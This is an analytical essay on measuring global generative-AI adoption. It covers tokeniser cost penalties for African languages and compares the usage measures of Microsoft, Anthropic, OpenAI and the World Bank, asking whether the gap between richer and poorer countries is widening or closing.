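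cost ratio = (tokens per word in the language ÷ tokens per word in English) × (words in the language ÷ words in English)

Amharic attaches many pronouns and prepositions to other words, so it usually needs fewer words than English. Suppose a hotline sends an answer that takes 300 words in English and 240 in Amharic. At the prices Somide recorded in June 2026, which were $10 per million tokens written by GPT-5 and $0.97 for Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, a million such answers would cost:

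- In English on GPT-5: 300 × 1.22 = 366 tokens each, or $3,660
- In Amharic on GPT-5: 240 × 8.97 = 2,153 tokens each, or about $21,500
- In Amharic on Gemma 4: 240 × 3.04 = 730 tokens each, or about $700

The Amharic answer on GPT-5 costs 5.9 times as much as the English one, rather than 7.4 times. People using a chatbot's free plan don't pay this extra cost, but an aid agency running a hotline does. Users still wait longer, because a model writes one token at a time and Amharic takes more tokens. Long conversations also reach the model's memory limit sooner. For a model with a 128,000-token limit, Somide puts this at about 105,000 English words or 14,000 Amharic ones.

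Newer tokenisers have narrowed the difference, though unevenly. Somide's figures for tokens per word, as a multiple of English, are:

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma 4 (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| Bambara in the N'Ko script | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

The word-count problem does not affect comparisons along a row, since the Amharic text has the same number of words whichever tokeniser is used. Amharic's penalty fell by about three-quarters between GPT-4 and Gemma 4, while N'Ko's hardly changed. Every African language was more expensive than English with every tokeniser in the study. European languages have a smaller penalty. Across the models and languages that Hakimov and colleagues tested, the median language other than English cost 31 per cent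 more to run than English and scored 10 per cent lower.

Somide found almost no link between a language's token cost and GPT-4o's accuracy in it. Wolof, for example, is fairly cheap to process, but the model did badly in it. This doesn't support Somide's conclusion that developers can switch to a cheaper tokeniser without worrying about quality, because Somide compared languages within one model, and switching tokeniser means switching model. In the example above, an Ethiopian health service that moved from GPT-5 to Gemma 4 would save about 97 per cent, but it would have to test whether the advice was still good enough.

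### Does better language support bring more users?

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* names Malawi and Laos among the countries where a low-resource language dominates and adoption is lower than income and internet access would predict. For the underlying calculation, Misra and colleagues classified 147 economies by main language and compared their AI User Share, Microsoft's estimate of the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI. In 2025 the average was 9.9 per cent in countries with a low-resource main language and 21.3 per cent elsewhere.

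Most of that gap is associated with poverty. Misra and colleagues compared the low-resource group with other countries, giving more weight to those with similar income, electricity, internet access and age structure. They estimated that without the language barrier, adoption in the low-resource group would have been 12.1 per cent instead of 10.0. This 2.1-point difference is the source of Microsoft's finding that language lowers adoption by about 20 per cent, and it is less than a fifth of the raw gap.

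The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.8 points, and two of the four methods tried gave intervals that just include zero. Few countries with high-resource languages are as poor as the low-resource group, so after weighting, the comparison is about as informative as one with 21 countries. The study also assigns each country one main language and counts Cameroon and Chad as high-resource, presumably because French is an official language, though many people there speak it poorly or not at all. Other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger effects. A bigger worry is that the estimate doesn't account for schooling or literacy. If people in low-resource-language countries have had less schooling, some of the apparent language effect is an effect of education.

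Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that AI User Share grew by 43 per cent in South Korea, 36 per cent in Thailand, 34 per cent in Japan and 31 per cent in Laos between the first half of 2025 and early 2026, compared with 18 per cent worldwide. It attributes much of this growth to better performance in local languages. Accuracy in Japanese on one standard test, for example, rose from about 50 per cent with GPT-3.5 Turbo to 80 per cent with GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English on a harder test. In South Korea, use rose sharply after the release of GPT-5, which was much better in Korean.

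The timing fits, but a new model usually improves in many ways at once. Microsoft also mentions image features, widespread smartphones and, in Japan, new national policies. Its list of the fastest-growing economies includes El Salvador, up 26 per cent, and Russia, up 25 per cent, even though chatbots already worked well in Spanish and Russian. Companies may also have worked hardest on Japanese and Korean because those markets were growing and could pay, so demand may have led to better models as well as resulting from them. Misra and colleagues class Japanese as a high-resource language, so Japan's experience is weak evidence of what better AI performance in Chichewa would do in Malawi.

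OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence because they record the language people use. By June 2026, more than half of ChatGPT's active users wrote mainly in a language other than English. Among languages with at least a million users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. Microsoft's separate usage records also list Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan among the countries where use is growing fast. But a language that started with very few users can easily top a ranking by percentage growth, and the million-user threshold leaves out many of the smaller languages where poor support would matter most.

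In 2024, when models were weaker, many people seem to have dealt with chatbots' poor performance in their own languages by writing in English. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, examined 686,722 conversations with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot from 227 countries and territories. In Asia and Africa, the share of users who wrote mainly in English was higher than the estimated share of people who know it. Other languages were rarely used if models scored below about 65 per cent in them on a standard test, and African languages, which averaged 41 per cent, were almost absent. People may have avoided a chatbot that was bad in their own language, or the first users in each country may have been mostly educated people who wrote English anyway. Daepp and Slaughter make no causal claim.

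Researchers could treat the release of a new model as a natural experiment to test whether better language quality increases use. Suppose a release greatly improves a model's Hausa but barely changes its Spanish. If use then rises faster among Hausa speakers than among Spanish speakers with similar incomes and similar earlier growth in use, language quality is the most likely reason. A company could get stronger evidence by giving the better model first to a randomly chosen half of its Hausa-speaking users and comparing how many in each half come back. This test would still miss people who have never tried a chatbot because they assume it would not understand them.

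## Usage counts from AI companies and web traffic

AI companies have the most evidence on who uses AI because their systems record every visit and message. Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI use such records to compare countries, while the World Bank estimates AI use from website visits. None of the four counts people directly, so each needs several steps and some assumptions to turn its data into estimates for a country.

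| Measure | Raw data | Divided by | Published as | Date of the levels given here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's AI User Share | Visits to AI sites from Windows computers | People aged 15 to 64 | Percentage who use generative AI, for 147 economies | April to June 2026 |
| Anthropic's AI Usage Index | Conversations with Claude | Share of working-age people | Ratio, where 1 is average | August and November 2025 |
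| OpenAI Signals | Messages from individual ChatGPT accounts | Population | Rank | Messages up to September 2026 |
| World Bank estimates | Visits to ChatGPT's website | Internet users | Percentage, by income group | April 2025 |

### Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft can see which sites many Windows users visit, because Windows sends it diagnostic data unless the user opts out. It cannot see most people's use of AI, much of which happens on phones. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion* how Microsoft uses the Windows data to estimate what percentage of a whole working-age population uses AI.

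The estimate starts with the share of Windows users who visit sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. It excludes anyone who uses their computer for less than 90 minutes a month, because such light use would lower the figure. Where unusually few users share their data, mainly in parts of Europe, the estimate is a weighted average of the country's figure and the world's. If a country's opt-in rate is a quarter of the average, the world figure gets three-quarters of the weight.

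The next step brings in people without a computer. Misra and colleagues estimate the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person, then rescale it:

device factor = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) ÷ (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

Nine in ten countries fall below the 90th-percentile ratio. Multiplying the device factor by the share of Windows users who use AI gives the share of people who use AI on a computer. Phone use is added by multiplying this share by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop web traffic, then subtracting the people likely to use both devices.

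Suppose 20 per cent of Windows users in a poor country use AI, the country has 12 computers for every 100 working-age people, and its mobile traffic is twice its desktop traffic. Across countries, the lowest ratio of computers to working-age people is 2 per 100, and the 90th percentile is 92 per 100.

- Device factor: 0.1 + 0.9 × (12 − 2) ÷ (92 − 2) = 0.2
- AI users on computers: 20% × 0.2 = 4%
- AI users on phones: 4% × 2 = 8%
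- Users of both: 4% × 8% = 0.3%
- AI User Share: 4% + 8% − 0.3% = 11.7%

The 0.1 at the start of the formula has a large effect on the estimate. Using the country's actual ratio of 12 computers per 100 people instead of 0.2 would give 7.1 per cent. The country with the fewest computers gets a factor five times its true ratio. Misra and colleagues add the 0.1 because estimates for such countries would otherwise look unrealistically low. They may be right, since many people there use AI only on a phone. But the adjustment is a judgement, and it raises estimates most in the countries with the least data.

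The phone step is also uncertain because it assumes that AI use divides between phones and computers the same way as overall web traffic, which Misra and colleagues admit is difficult to check. In a poor country, the people with computers are disproportionately students and office workers, who probably use chatbots more than the average phone owner does. If so, the method overstates use. It may understate use in countries where almost everyone goes online by phone, because Microsoft substitutes the regional average when a country's mobile ratio is more than 1.8 times that average.

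Some countries have too little traffic for separate estimates. The 2025 paper groups Burundi, Eritrea, Ethiopia, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda into one East African region with a single figure. Most of these countries are low-income, and readers can't tell from that figure whether Uganda was ahead of Somalia.

According to Microsoft, 18.8 per cent of the world's working-age people used AI in the second quarter of 2026, with rates of 28.8 per cent in the Global North and 16.2 per cent in the Global South. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026), which reports these figures, also gives rates of 73.3 per cent for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3 per cent for Singapore and 13.4 per cent for Thailand.

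The three averages imply that about four-fifths of working-age people live in the Global South. Roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users therefore live there, even though the usage rate is much lower than in the Global North. Most of these users probably don't live in the poorest countries, because Microsoft's definition of the Global South also includes most of Latin America and much of Asia.

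### Anthropic's AI Usage Index

Anthropic's measure needs fewer assumptions because it describes only Anthropic's own product. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, took 1 million conversations from Claude's website, covering the free and Pro plans, and worked out each country's share. The index then adjusts for the size of the country:

AI Usage Index = country's share of Claude conversations ÷ country's share of working-age people

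Suppose people have 10 million conversations with Claude in a week. Two countries each have 1 per cent of working-age people. Country A accounts for 20,000 of the conversations and country B for 300,000.

- Country A: 0.2% of conversations ÷ 1% of people = 0.2
- Country B: 3% of conversations ÷ 1% of people = 3

The average working-age person in B therefore uses Claude 15 times as much as the average one in A. If use doubles in every country, both indexes stay the same. If it doubles only in B, the world total rises to 10.3 million and A's index falls to 0.19, even though people in A use Claude as much as before. The index can show which countries use Claude more per person, but not whether use in a poor country is rising.

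In August 2025 Israel had the highest index, at 7, followed by Singapore at 4.57, Australia at 4.10, New Zealand at 4.05 and South Korea at 3.73. Indonesia had 0.36, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2, so the average working-age person in Singapore used Claude about 23 times as much as the average working-age person in Nigeria. According to Anthropic (2026), the distribution across countries was almost unchanged in November 2025, when Denmark, for example, had an index of 2.1. Anthropic has since published another edition, based on use in February 2026.

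Anthropic's index seems to calculate each country's share of working-age people using only the countries in its data, which leave out China. India had 7.2 per cent of Claude use and an index of 0.27, which implies that it has 27 per cent of working-age people (7.2 ÷ 0.27), but its true share of the world's working-age people is just under a fifth. Using the whole world's working-age population would raise every country's index by about 40 per cent, so comparisons between countries still hold, but an index of 1 is not quite the world average.

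The index also counts conversations rather than people, so one programmer in Lagos who starts 50 conversations with Claude in a week adds as much to Nigeria's index as 50 people who each start one.

### ChatGPT messages and website visits

ChatGPT has far more users than Claude, but OpenAI publishes less about where its users are. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, last updated in October 2026, samples messages from Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts and maps each country's rank by messages per person. It leaves out countries with too little data and those where OpenAI does not operate.

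Ranking countries by messages per person does not show how large the gaps between them are. The country in 40th place could send 1 per cent more messages per person than the one in 41st, or twice as many. The measure also combines how many people use ChatGPT with how much each of them uses it. If 10 per cent of people in one country send 20 messages a month each, and 40 per cent in another send 5 each, both countries average 2 messages per person and rank equally, though the share of people using ChatGPT is four times as high in the second.

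The World Bank's estimates can be turned into a percentage of people. According to Misra and colleagues, the World Bank uses traffic data from Semrush, a marketing-data company, to estimate what share of internet users are using generative AI. In April 2025 about 25 per cent of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7 per cent in low-income ones. Since most people in low-income countries were offline, the share of the whole population was lower still:

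| | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Internet users who used ChatGPT | 25% | 0.7% |
| People who used the internet | 93% | 23% |
| People who used ChatGPT (the first row × the second) | 23% | 0.16% |
| Roughly | 1 person in 4 | 1 person in 620 |

The rate in rich countries was about 36 times that in poor ones among internet users, and about 144 times among all people. The second figure depends on the estimate of internet use. ITU's 2026 figure of 32 per cent for poor countries would lower it to about 104.

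Counts of website visits leave out people who use the ChatGPT app. The undercount is probably larger in poor countries, where people mostly go online by phone, so the 0.7 per cent is likely too low.

Even so, these figures are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's. In 2025 Microsoft's average for countries whose main language is low-resource, many of them poor, was 9.9 per cent of working-age people, about 60 times the World Bank's figure for low-income countries. The two figures cover different countries, age groups and products, and Microsoft's includes every chatbot, but these differences probably do not explain so large a gap. The 0.1 in Microsoft's device formula raises its figures for poor countries, and missing app use lowers the World Bank's. The true level of AI use in the poorest countries is probably between the two, but it cannot be determined precisely with either method.

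Misra and colleagues find fairly high AI use among people who are online in lower-income countries, and take it as a sign that more people there would use AI if they had better internet access. But if the device formula overstates use in countries with few computers, dividing by a small online population makes the overstatement larger.

The same calculation is more reassuring for the Global South as a whole. Microsoft puts internet use at 90.1 per cent in the Global North and 65.7 per cent in the South. On its figures for early 2026, about 31 per cent of internet users in the North used AI, compared with 23 per cent in the South. Large middle-income countries dominate the Southern average, and the gap between them and rich countries is much smaller than the one the World Bank found for the poorest group.

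### AI use and national income

Richer countries use AI more on every one of these measures for which levels are available. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between AI User Share and income per person, where 1 would mean that countries rank in the same order on both. Part of this correlation comes from the formula, which multiplies by the number of computers. Richer countries have more computers, so their AI User Share would be higher even if Windows users everywhere were equally likely to use AI.

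Anthropic's index has no such adjustment, which makes it cleaner evidence on this point, though only for one company's product. In its January 2026 report Anthropic estimated that 1 per cent more income per person goes with 0.7 per cent more use of Claude per person. For larger differences in income, the relationship works as follows:

ratio of use = (ratio of incomes)^0.7

A country with twice the income of another would have about 1.6 times the use, and one with ten times the income would have 5 times the use. The estimate compares countries at one moment, so it doesn't show that a country's use would grow by this much if it became richer.

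Strauss (2026), in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, reanalysed the same data, splitting the 114 countries by income into three groups of 38 and letting the link between income and Claude use differ between groups. The figure was 0.76 for the poorest group, 0.44 for the middle one and 0.63 for the richest, against 0.69 for all countries. Incomes in the middle group run from about $9,300 in South Africa to $38,200 in Poland. Poland would be expected to use Claude 2.7 times as much as South Africa at 0.69, but 1.9 times as much at 0.44.

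So the link is weaker among middle-income countries but still present, and 38 countries are too few to estimate it precisely. Removing the outliers changes Anthropic's overall figure by only about 5 per cent, so a few unusual countries do not explain the result. Strauss's groups also differ from the World Bank's. Poland is a high-income country by the World Bank's thresholds, while India and Indonesia fall into Strauss's poorest group.

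Strauss goes further and concludes that middle-income countries use AI more than their wealth would predict. The 0.44 doesn't establish that, because it measures how fast use rises with income within the group. Use could rise slowly with income even if every country in the group used AI less than expected. Strauss's suggestion that schooling, English and good infrastructure explain the pattern is plausible, but the reanalysis does not test it.

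Countries with similar incomes differ a lot in AI use, which is a reason to doubt that income alone explains it. Thailand and South Africa are both upper-middle-income countries, but in the first quarter of 2026 Microsoft's measure of AI use was 12.4 per cent in Thailand and 23.1 per cent in South Africa. IT-Online reports that South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies. Wider knowledge of English in South Africa may partly explain the difference.

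The measures also disagree about some rich countries. Israel is first on Anthropic's index but was 13th on Microsoft's in early 2026. Strauss finds that the Gulf states use Claude less than their wealth predicts, whereas Microsoft ranks the United Arab Emirates first and Qatar tenth. Claude is popular with programmers, so Anthropic's index may partly reflect the size of a country's software industry. A government could judge its progress very differently depending on which ranking it used.

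### How deeply people use AI

The first two measures show little about depth of use, which has to be judged from the content of conversations. Anthropic has Claude sort anonymised conversations by task and by how the person works with the model. "Automation" means that someone hands over a whole task, and "augmentation" means that they learn, ask for feedback or work on something together with Claude.

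In August 2025, coding made up over half of Claude use in India and about a third worldwide. Appel and colleagues found that people in low-use countries were more likely to hand over complete tasks, after allowing for the different mix of tasks. People in high-use countries did more learning and back-and-forth work. Anthropic also reports that coursework takes up the largest share of use in the countries with the lowest income per person, and that personal use is highest in rich countries.

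A Kenyan developer who has Claude write a whole program may gain more than a Dane who discusses holiday plans with it, so the way people in rich countries use Claude is not necessarily more mature. The figures are also averages over users, and the few people who use Claude in a poor country are not typical of its population. If they are mostly programmers and students, the average task will look demanding even though almost nobody else in the country uses Claude.

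Differences of a few percentage points between countries could easily come from the model that classified the conversations or from the month studied. Anthropic counted 49 per cent of the August 2025 conversations as automation when a newer Claude model sorted them, and 45 per cent when an older one did. The share of conversations in which people delegated a task with little further discussion rose from 27 to 39 per cent between January and August 2025, then fell to 32 per cent by November.

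Anthropic found that the education level of Claude's answers tends to match that of the question, so people who write like graduates tend to get graduate-level answers. Anthropic infers that countries with more schooling may gain more from AI even where adoption is the same. If so, measuring adoption alone would overstate how equally the benefits spread. But the match doesn't show that people who get simpler answers gain less from them, since a simple answer may be just what a farmer wants, for example.

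In January 2026, OpenAI reported on how much people in different countries use its reasoning features, which let a model work on a problem at length before it answers. Among the 70 or so countries with the most ChatGPT users, the leading ones used these features about three times as much per person as the lagging ones. This group probably leaves out most low-income countries, where the gap is likely to be larger. The free plan also limits how much reasoning a person can use, so some of the gap may come from what people can pay rather than from their skill or interest. The figures don't measure whether deeper use made anyone better off.

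### What the counts miss

China, with nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people, is the biggest gap in these data. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, Anthropic's country data leave China out, and counts of visits to ChatGPT's site miss people who use Chinese chatbots. Microsoft gives an estimate for China but warns that its Windows data are limited there, as they are in Russia and Iran. It still lists Russia and Iran among the countries where use has grown fastest. Because China makes up so much of the Global South, an error in its figure would noticeably change the Global South's average.

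Counts of conversations or messages include everything a family asks on a shared phone, but counts of users leave out some family members. Families in poor countries share phones more often, so user counts probably miss more people there. Microsoft's formula has no term for shared devices or for virtual private networks (VPNs), which route traffic through a server elsewhere and make it appear to come from another country.

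VPNs can greatly distort usage counts for small countries. Singapore, which ranks second on both Microsoft's and Anthropic's measures, has roughly 4 million working-age residents. If one in a thousand working-age people in China reached a chatbot through a server in Singapore, that would add about a million apparent users. Companies can screen out some known VPN addresses, but not all of them. Singapore's rank is still believable because the country is rich and highly connected, but its exact usage level is less reliable.

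People increasingly use AI through other services, such as search engines, messaging apps and phone hotlines, and usage counts miss most of this too. Microsoft looks for visits to AI sites. Anthropic's breakdown by country covers only its own website and omits traffic from firms that build products on Claude. A Kenyan company whose WhatsApp assistant runs on Claude could answer a million farmers' questions without raising Kenya's index. This may be the largest omission for poor people, because these services are the ones that reach people without a computer, a subscription or much schooling.

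Leaving out institutional accounts creates the opposite problem, because it probably makes the gap between rich and poorer countries look smaller than it is. Rich countries have more firms that buy such accounts. OpenAI Signals excludes accounts managed by employers, schools and governments, as well as Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and OpenAI acknowledges that business and technical use is probably under-represented. The omission could also lower a country's rank after a policy that increased use. For example, if a ministry bought ChatGPT accounts for all its teachers and they stopped using their personal ones, their messages would disappear from the data.

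### Dependence on company data

Much of the data that independent bodies publish on this subject comes from AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report*, which a group of outside experts writes for governments, and Our World in Data both use Microsoft's series to compare adoption across countries. The same percentage in all three places is therefore a single estimate based on one device formula. Microsoft calls the series the strongest measure available for comparing countries but adds that no single metric is perfect.

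Companies could also drop or change a measure at any time. Microsoft sells AI products, and Anthropic and OpenAI depend on them, so each has an interest in how widespread AI appears to be. There is no sign that any of them has adjusted figures for that reason, and their main findings are not especially favorable to them, since all three report large gaps between countries. A more ordinary problem is that outsiders cannot repeat the early steps of the analysis. Microsoft publishes its results for each country, but only Microsoft has the Windows records. Anthropic, however, released its country data, which made Strauss's criticism possible.

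Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed their own studies of how people use Claude. The company acknowledges that only a handful of AI developers hold data on real use, and that other researchers must choose between the developers' own analyses and public datasets that lean towards casual use. In the pilot, Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups totals to analyse. The groups could ask their own questions, such as what people in low-income countries use Claude for, but they still had to trust the company's count.

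## Whether the usage gap is widening or closing

In 2026 the three companies with the most data on AI use disagreed about whether the usage gap between richer and poorer countries was widening or closing. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) reported in January that the gap was widening, and Microsoft has repeated this in each edition since. Anthropic found in the same month that low-use countries were neither catching up nor falling further behind. In August, OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reported that the gap was closing. The companies track different products, but much of the disagreement comes from how they define the gap.

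### Difference, ratio and growth

Microsoft has now estimated the share of working-age people who use generative AI for four periods. The last two columns come from its May 2026 edition and from RYT9's report on the September edition.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
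| Difference in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North as a multiple of South | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Growth since the previous period, North | – | 7.9% | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Growth since the previous period, South | – | 7.6% | 9.2% | 5.2% |

Microsoft measures the gap as the difference between usage rates in the North and South, which grew by 2.8 percentage points. The ratio between the two rates hardly changed, because use grew by 26 per cent in the North and 24 per cent in the South between the first and last columns. When two groups grow at nearly the same rate, the one that starts higher adds more points. Microsoft's statement that adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North in early 2026 is true in percentage points (2.8 against 1.3) but not in percentage growth (11.3 against 9.2 per cent).

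The periods also differ in length. The first two last six months and the others three, so the midpoints of consecutive periods are 4.5 months apart going into early 2026 and 3 months apart after that. The difference grew by about 0.33 points a month over the first interval and 0.17 points a month over the second. In the latest quarter, usage in the South grew slightly faster in percentage terms, though rounding could account for this.

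The ratio's trend is also less sensitive than the difference to errors in Microsoft's method. Suppose its adjustment for countries with few computers made reported use in the South twice the true figure in every period. True use would then have risen from about 6.6 to 8.1 per cent, and the difference from 16 points to almost 21, but growth in the South would still be 24 per cent. A constant error of this kind changes the size of the gap but not whether the ratio is rising.

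Which countries seem to be doing best also depends on the measure. According to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's September edition, South Korea gained the most percentage points in the second quarter of 2026 (from 37.1 to 40.6 per cent), Japan grew the most in relative terms (from 22.5 to 24.7 per cent), and Saudi Arabia climbed the most places, from 30th to 25th. The headline gives the growth in world use as 1 per cent, but use rose by 1 percentage point, from 17.8 to 18.8 per cent, which is growth of 5.6 per cent.

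The choice between percentage points and percentage growth matters more for poorer countries. Microsoft's January list of the ten largest gains in percentage points contains only high-income economies. Its May list, which uses percentage growth since the first half of 2025, includes Laos, Vietnam, Cambodia and Kyrgyzstan, each up by a quarter or more. Usage in the South as a whole grew by 18 per cent over that time, so growth elsewhere in the South must have been slower than in these countries. None of the fifteen countries on the May list is African.

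### Growth from a low base, and rank

In June 2026, OpenAI published evidence that poorer countries are catching up. Its charts showed weekly ChatGPT users by region, each compared with that region's own level in July 2023. The number of users had grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and in the countries that score lowest on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, schooling and life expectancy.

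Growth of this kind favours whoever started near zero. Take two invented countries:

| | July 2023 | July 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer country | 0.1% | 3% | 30 times |
| Richer country | 5% | 25% | 5 times |
| Difference in points | 4.9 | 22 | |
| Richer as a multiple of poorer | 50 | 8.3 | |

A poorer country can catch up with a richer one in the ratio of their usage rates while falling further behind in percentage points. OpenAI's charts are evidence that the ratio between richer and poorer countries has fallen since 2023, at least for ChatGPT, but they are weak evidence about the present. Because the charts show cumulative growth, a poorer country that stopped catching up in early 2025 and has since grown at the same rate as a richer one would still have a much higher line in 2026. OpenAI and Microsoft could both be right if the ratio fell quickly in the first two years,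 when almost nobody in poor countries used a chatbot, and has stayed level since.

The August announcement relies on the second kind of evidence, changes in rank. OpenAI ranks 144 countries by messages per person, and Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed the most between the first and second quarters of 2026. None of them is a low-income or lower-middle-income country. The previous quarter's list, in OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026), is better evidence about poor countries because Haiti rose from 91st to 82nd and Tanzania from 102nd to 96th, though the list also includes Japan and Austria.

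A country can climb a ranking while the gap between it and the leader grows. Suppose a country in 91st place sends 10 messages per person a month, the nine countries just above it send between 10 and 11, and the leader sends 200. If the country rises to 11.5, the nine stay the same and the leader rises to 230, the country climbs nine places, but its distance from the leader grows from 190 messages to 218.5, and the leader still sends 20 times as many. A country can also slip in a ranking while its lead over poorer countries grows. The United States fell from 23rd to 24th in Microsoft's ranking in the second half of 2025, although its usage rose by 2 points, twice the South's average gain. OpenAI correctly warned that the changes in its May list "reflect relative movement, not total usage", but the August announcement presents the same kind of evidence as a sign that the gap is closing.

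Trends in one company's data reflect changes in its market share as well as the growth of AI. Microsoft estimates that use of DeepSeek, a free Chinese chatbot, is two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. If Africans are moving to DeepSeek, OpenAI's data understate how fast African use of AI is growing. But OpenAI's data also leave out employers' accounts, which makes growth in rich countries look slower than it is. Nobody outside the companies can tell which effect is larger.

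### Claude use across countries and American states

The Financial Times covered Anthropic's January report under a headline about AI deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) objected that the report did not really support that claim. The objection was fair about change over time, since the distribution of Claude use across countries had barely moved in three months.

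In its next edition, Anthropic found that the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 per cent of the total in February 2026, up from 45 per cent. The total is the sum of each country's use per person, so Luxembourg counts as much as India despite its much smaller population. The rise is small, and each edition samples a single week. Coursework fell from 19 to 12 per cent of conversations between the two samples, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Coursework makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries, so the holidays may explain some of the rise.

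Within the United States, low-use states have been catching up with high-use ones. Anthropic describes the process with a simple model in which each place's usage index, where 1 is average, moves towards 1 every quarter:

index next quarter = (index this quarter)^β

Places catch up more slowly when β is closer to 1. A β of 0.99 roughly matches the half-century that earlier technologies took to spread across the United States. Nigeria's index was 0.2 in August 2025. With a β of 0.99, it would take 17 years to reach about 0.45. With a β of 0.89, one of Anthropic's estimates for American states, it would take about 18 months. The model's premise that every place ends up at the average is a bold assumption for Nigeria.

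From the first three months of data, Anthropic estimated that the states would reach equal use in two to five years. After three more months of data, it changed the estimate to five to nine years. Random error is one reason to distrust such short comparisons. A place whose count happens to be low in one sample will usually look higher in the next, even if its use hasn't grown. Anthropic tried to correct for this by predicting each state's starting level from the kinds of jobs people do there, and the estimated pace fell. OpenAI's lists of the countries that rose most in a single quarter have the same weakness and are not corrected for it.

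### Why a gap can grow before it shrinks

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Few people take them up at first, then many do within a few years, and growth slows once most of those who want the technology have it. A common formula is

share of people using it = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−speed × (year − midpoint)))

where the ceiling is the share who will ever use the technology, the midpoint is the year when half of them do, and e is about 2.718. Suppose two countries have the same ceiling of 80 per cent and the same speed of 0.5, and the second is always exactly four years behind the first:

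| Year | First country | Second country | Difference in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.8% | 0.5% | 3.3 | 7.1 |
| 4 | 21.5% | 3.8% | 17.7 | 5.7 |
| 8 | 58.5% | 21.5% | 37.0 | 2.7 |
| 12 | 76.2% | 58.5% | 17.7 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 79.5% | 76.2% | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The second country follows exactly the same path as the first, only later. The difference between them still grows more than tenfold over the first eight years, so someone who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the second country was failing. The ratio falls throughout.

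Microsoft's ratio has not fallen, which suggests that the South is doing somewhat worse than if it were following the North's path a few years late. If two places follow the same curve at different times, and everyone eventually uses AI, the ratio between their numbers of users per non-user stays constant. In the first half of 2025 the North had 0.297 users per non-user and the South had 0.151, a ratio of 1.97. By the second quarter of 2026 the North had 0.404. On the same curve, the South would have had 0.205, or 17.0 per cent of people using AI, and the gap would have been 11.8 percentage points. The South's actual share was 16.2 per cent, and the gap was 12.6 points.

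So about 2 of the 2.8 points of widening are what we would expect from a late start, and the other 0.8 comes from slower growth in the South. This calculation is rough because it treats two very mixed groups of countries as if each had a single curve, and a change in Microsoft's method could easily produce a 0.8-point difference. I would not read much into the result beyond its direction.

AI use may also level off at a lower share of the population in poor countries than in rich ones, and then the gap never closes. If use levels off at 80 per cent in a rich country and 30 per cent in a poor one, the final gap is 50 points however fast each country gets there. In low-income countries, where most people are still offline, use is more likely to level off at a low share unless many more people get phones and connections or use AI through voice calls.

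### What happened with earlier technologies

In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2018), the economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri studied how some 25 technologies spread over two centuries. They separated the lag between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country from how intensively people use it once it has finished spreading, such as how much electricity they consume or how many tonnes they send by rail for a given level of income. A single adoption figure combines the two.

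Steamships and mechanised spinning took more than a century to reach a typical country, while the personal computer and the internet took less than two decades. The gap between richer and poorer countries in how soon they adopted new technologies also narrowed. But poorer countries fell further behind in how much they used each newer technology. Comin and Mestieri estimate that differences in when technologies arrived explain much of the divergence in incomes in the nineteenth century, and that differences in how much countries used them explain most of it in the twentieth.

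AI fits the first half of this pattern. In its 2025 report, Microsoft counted more than 1.2 billion people who had used AI within three years, a faster start than the internet or the smartphone had. People in most poor countries could use ChatGPT soon after its release. If the second half holds too, the share of people who have tried a chatbot could converge across countries while the gap in what they do with it grows. None of the three companies publishes trend data that would show this.

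Anthropic has some evidence on how an early lead might last. In February 2026, people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher than newer users, or about 4 points higher after adjusting for task, model, language and country. If people get better with practice, countries that started early will be ahead in skill even after the number of users evens out. But Claude itself judged which conversations succeeded, and some of the advantage is probably selection, because people who got little from Claude will have left before six months.

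### Measures that would settle the question

OpenAI could settle its part of the dispute by publishing messages per person for each country instead of ranks. Anyone could then calculate the difference and the ratio for ChatGPT. OpenAI already has the per-person numbers, since it needs them to make the ranking.

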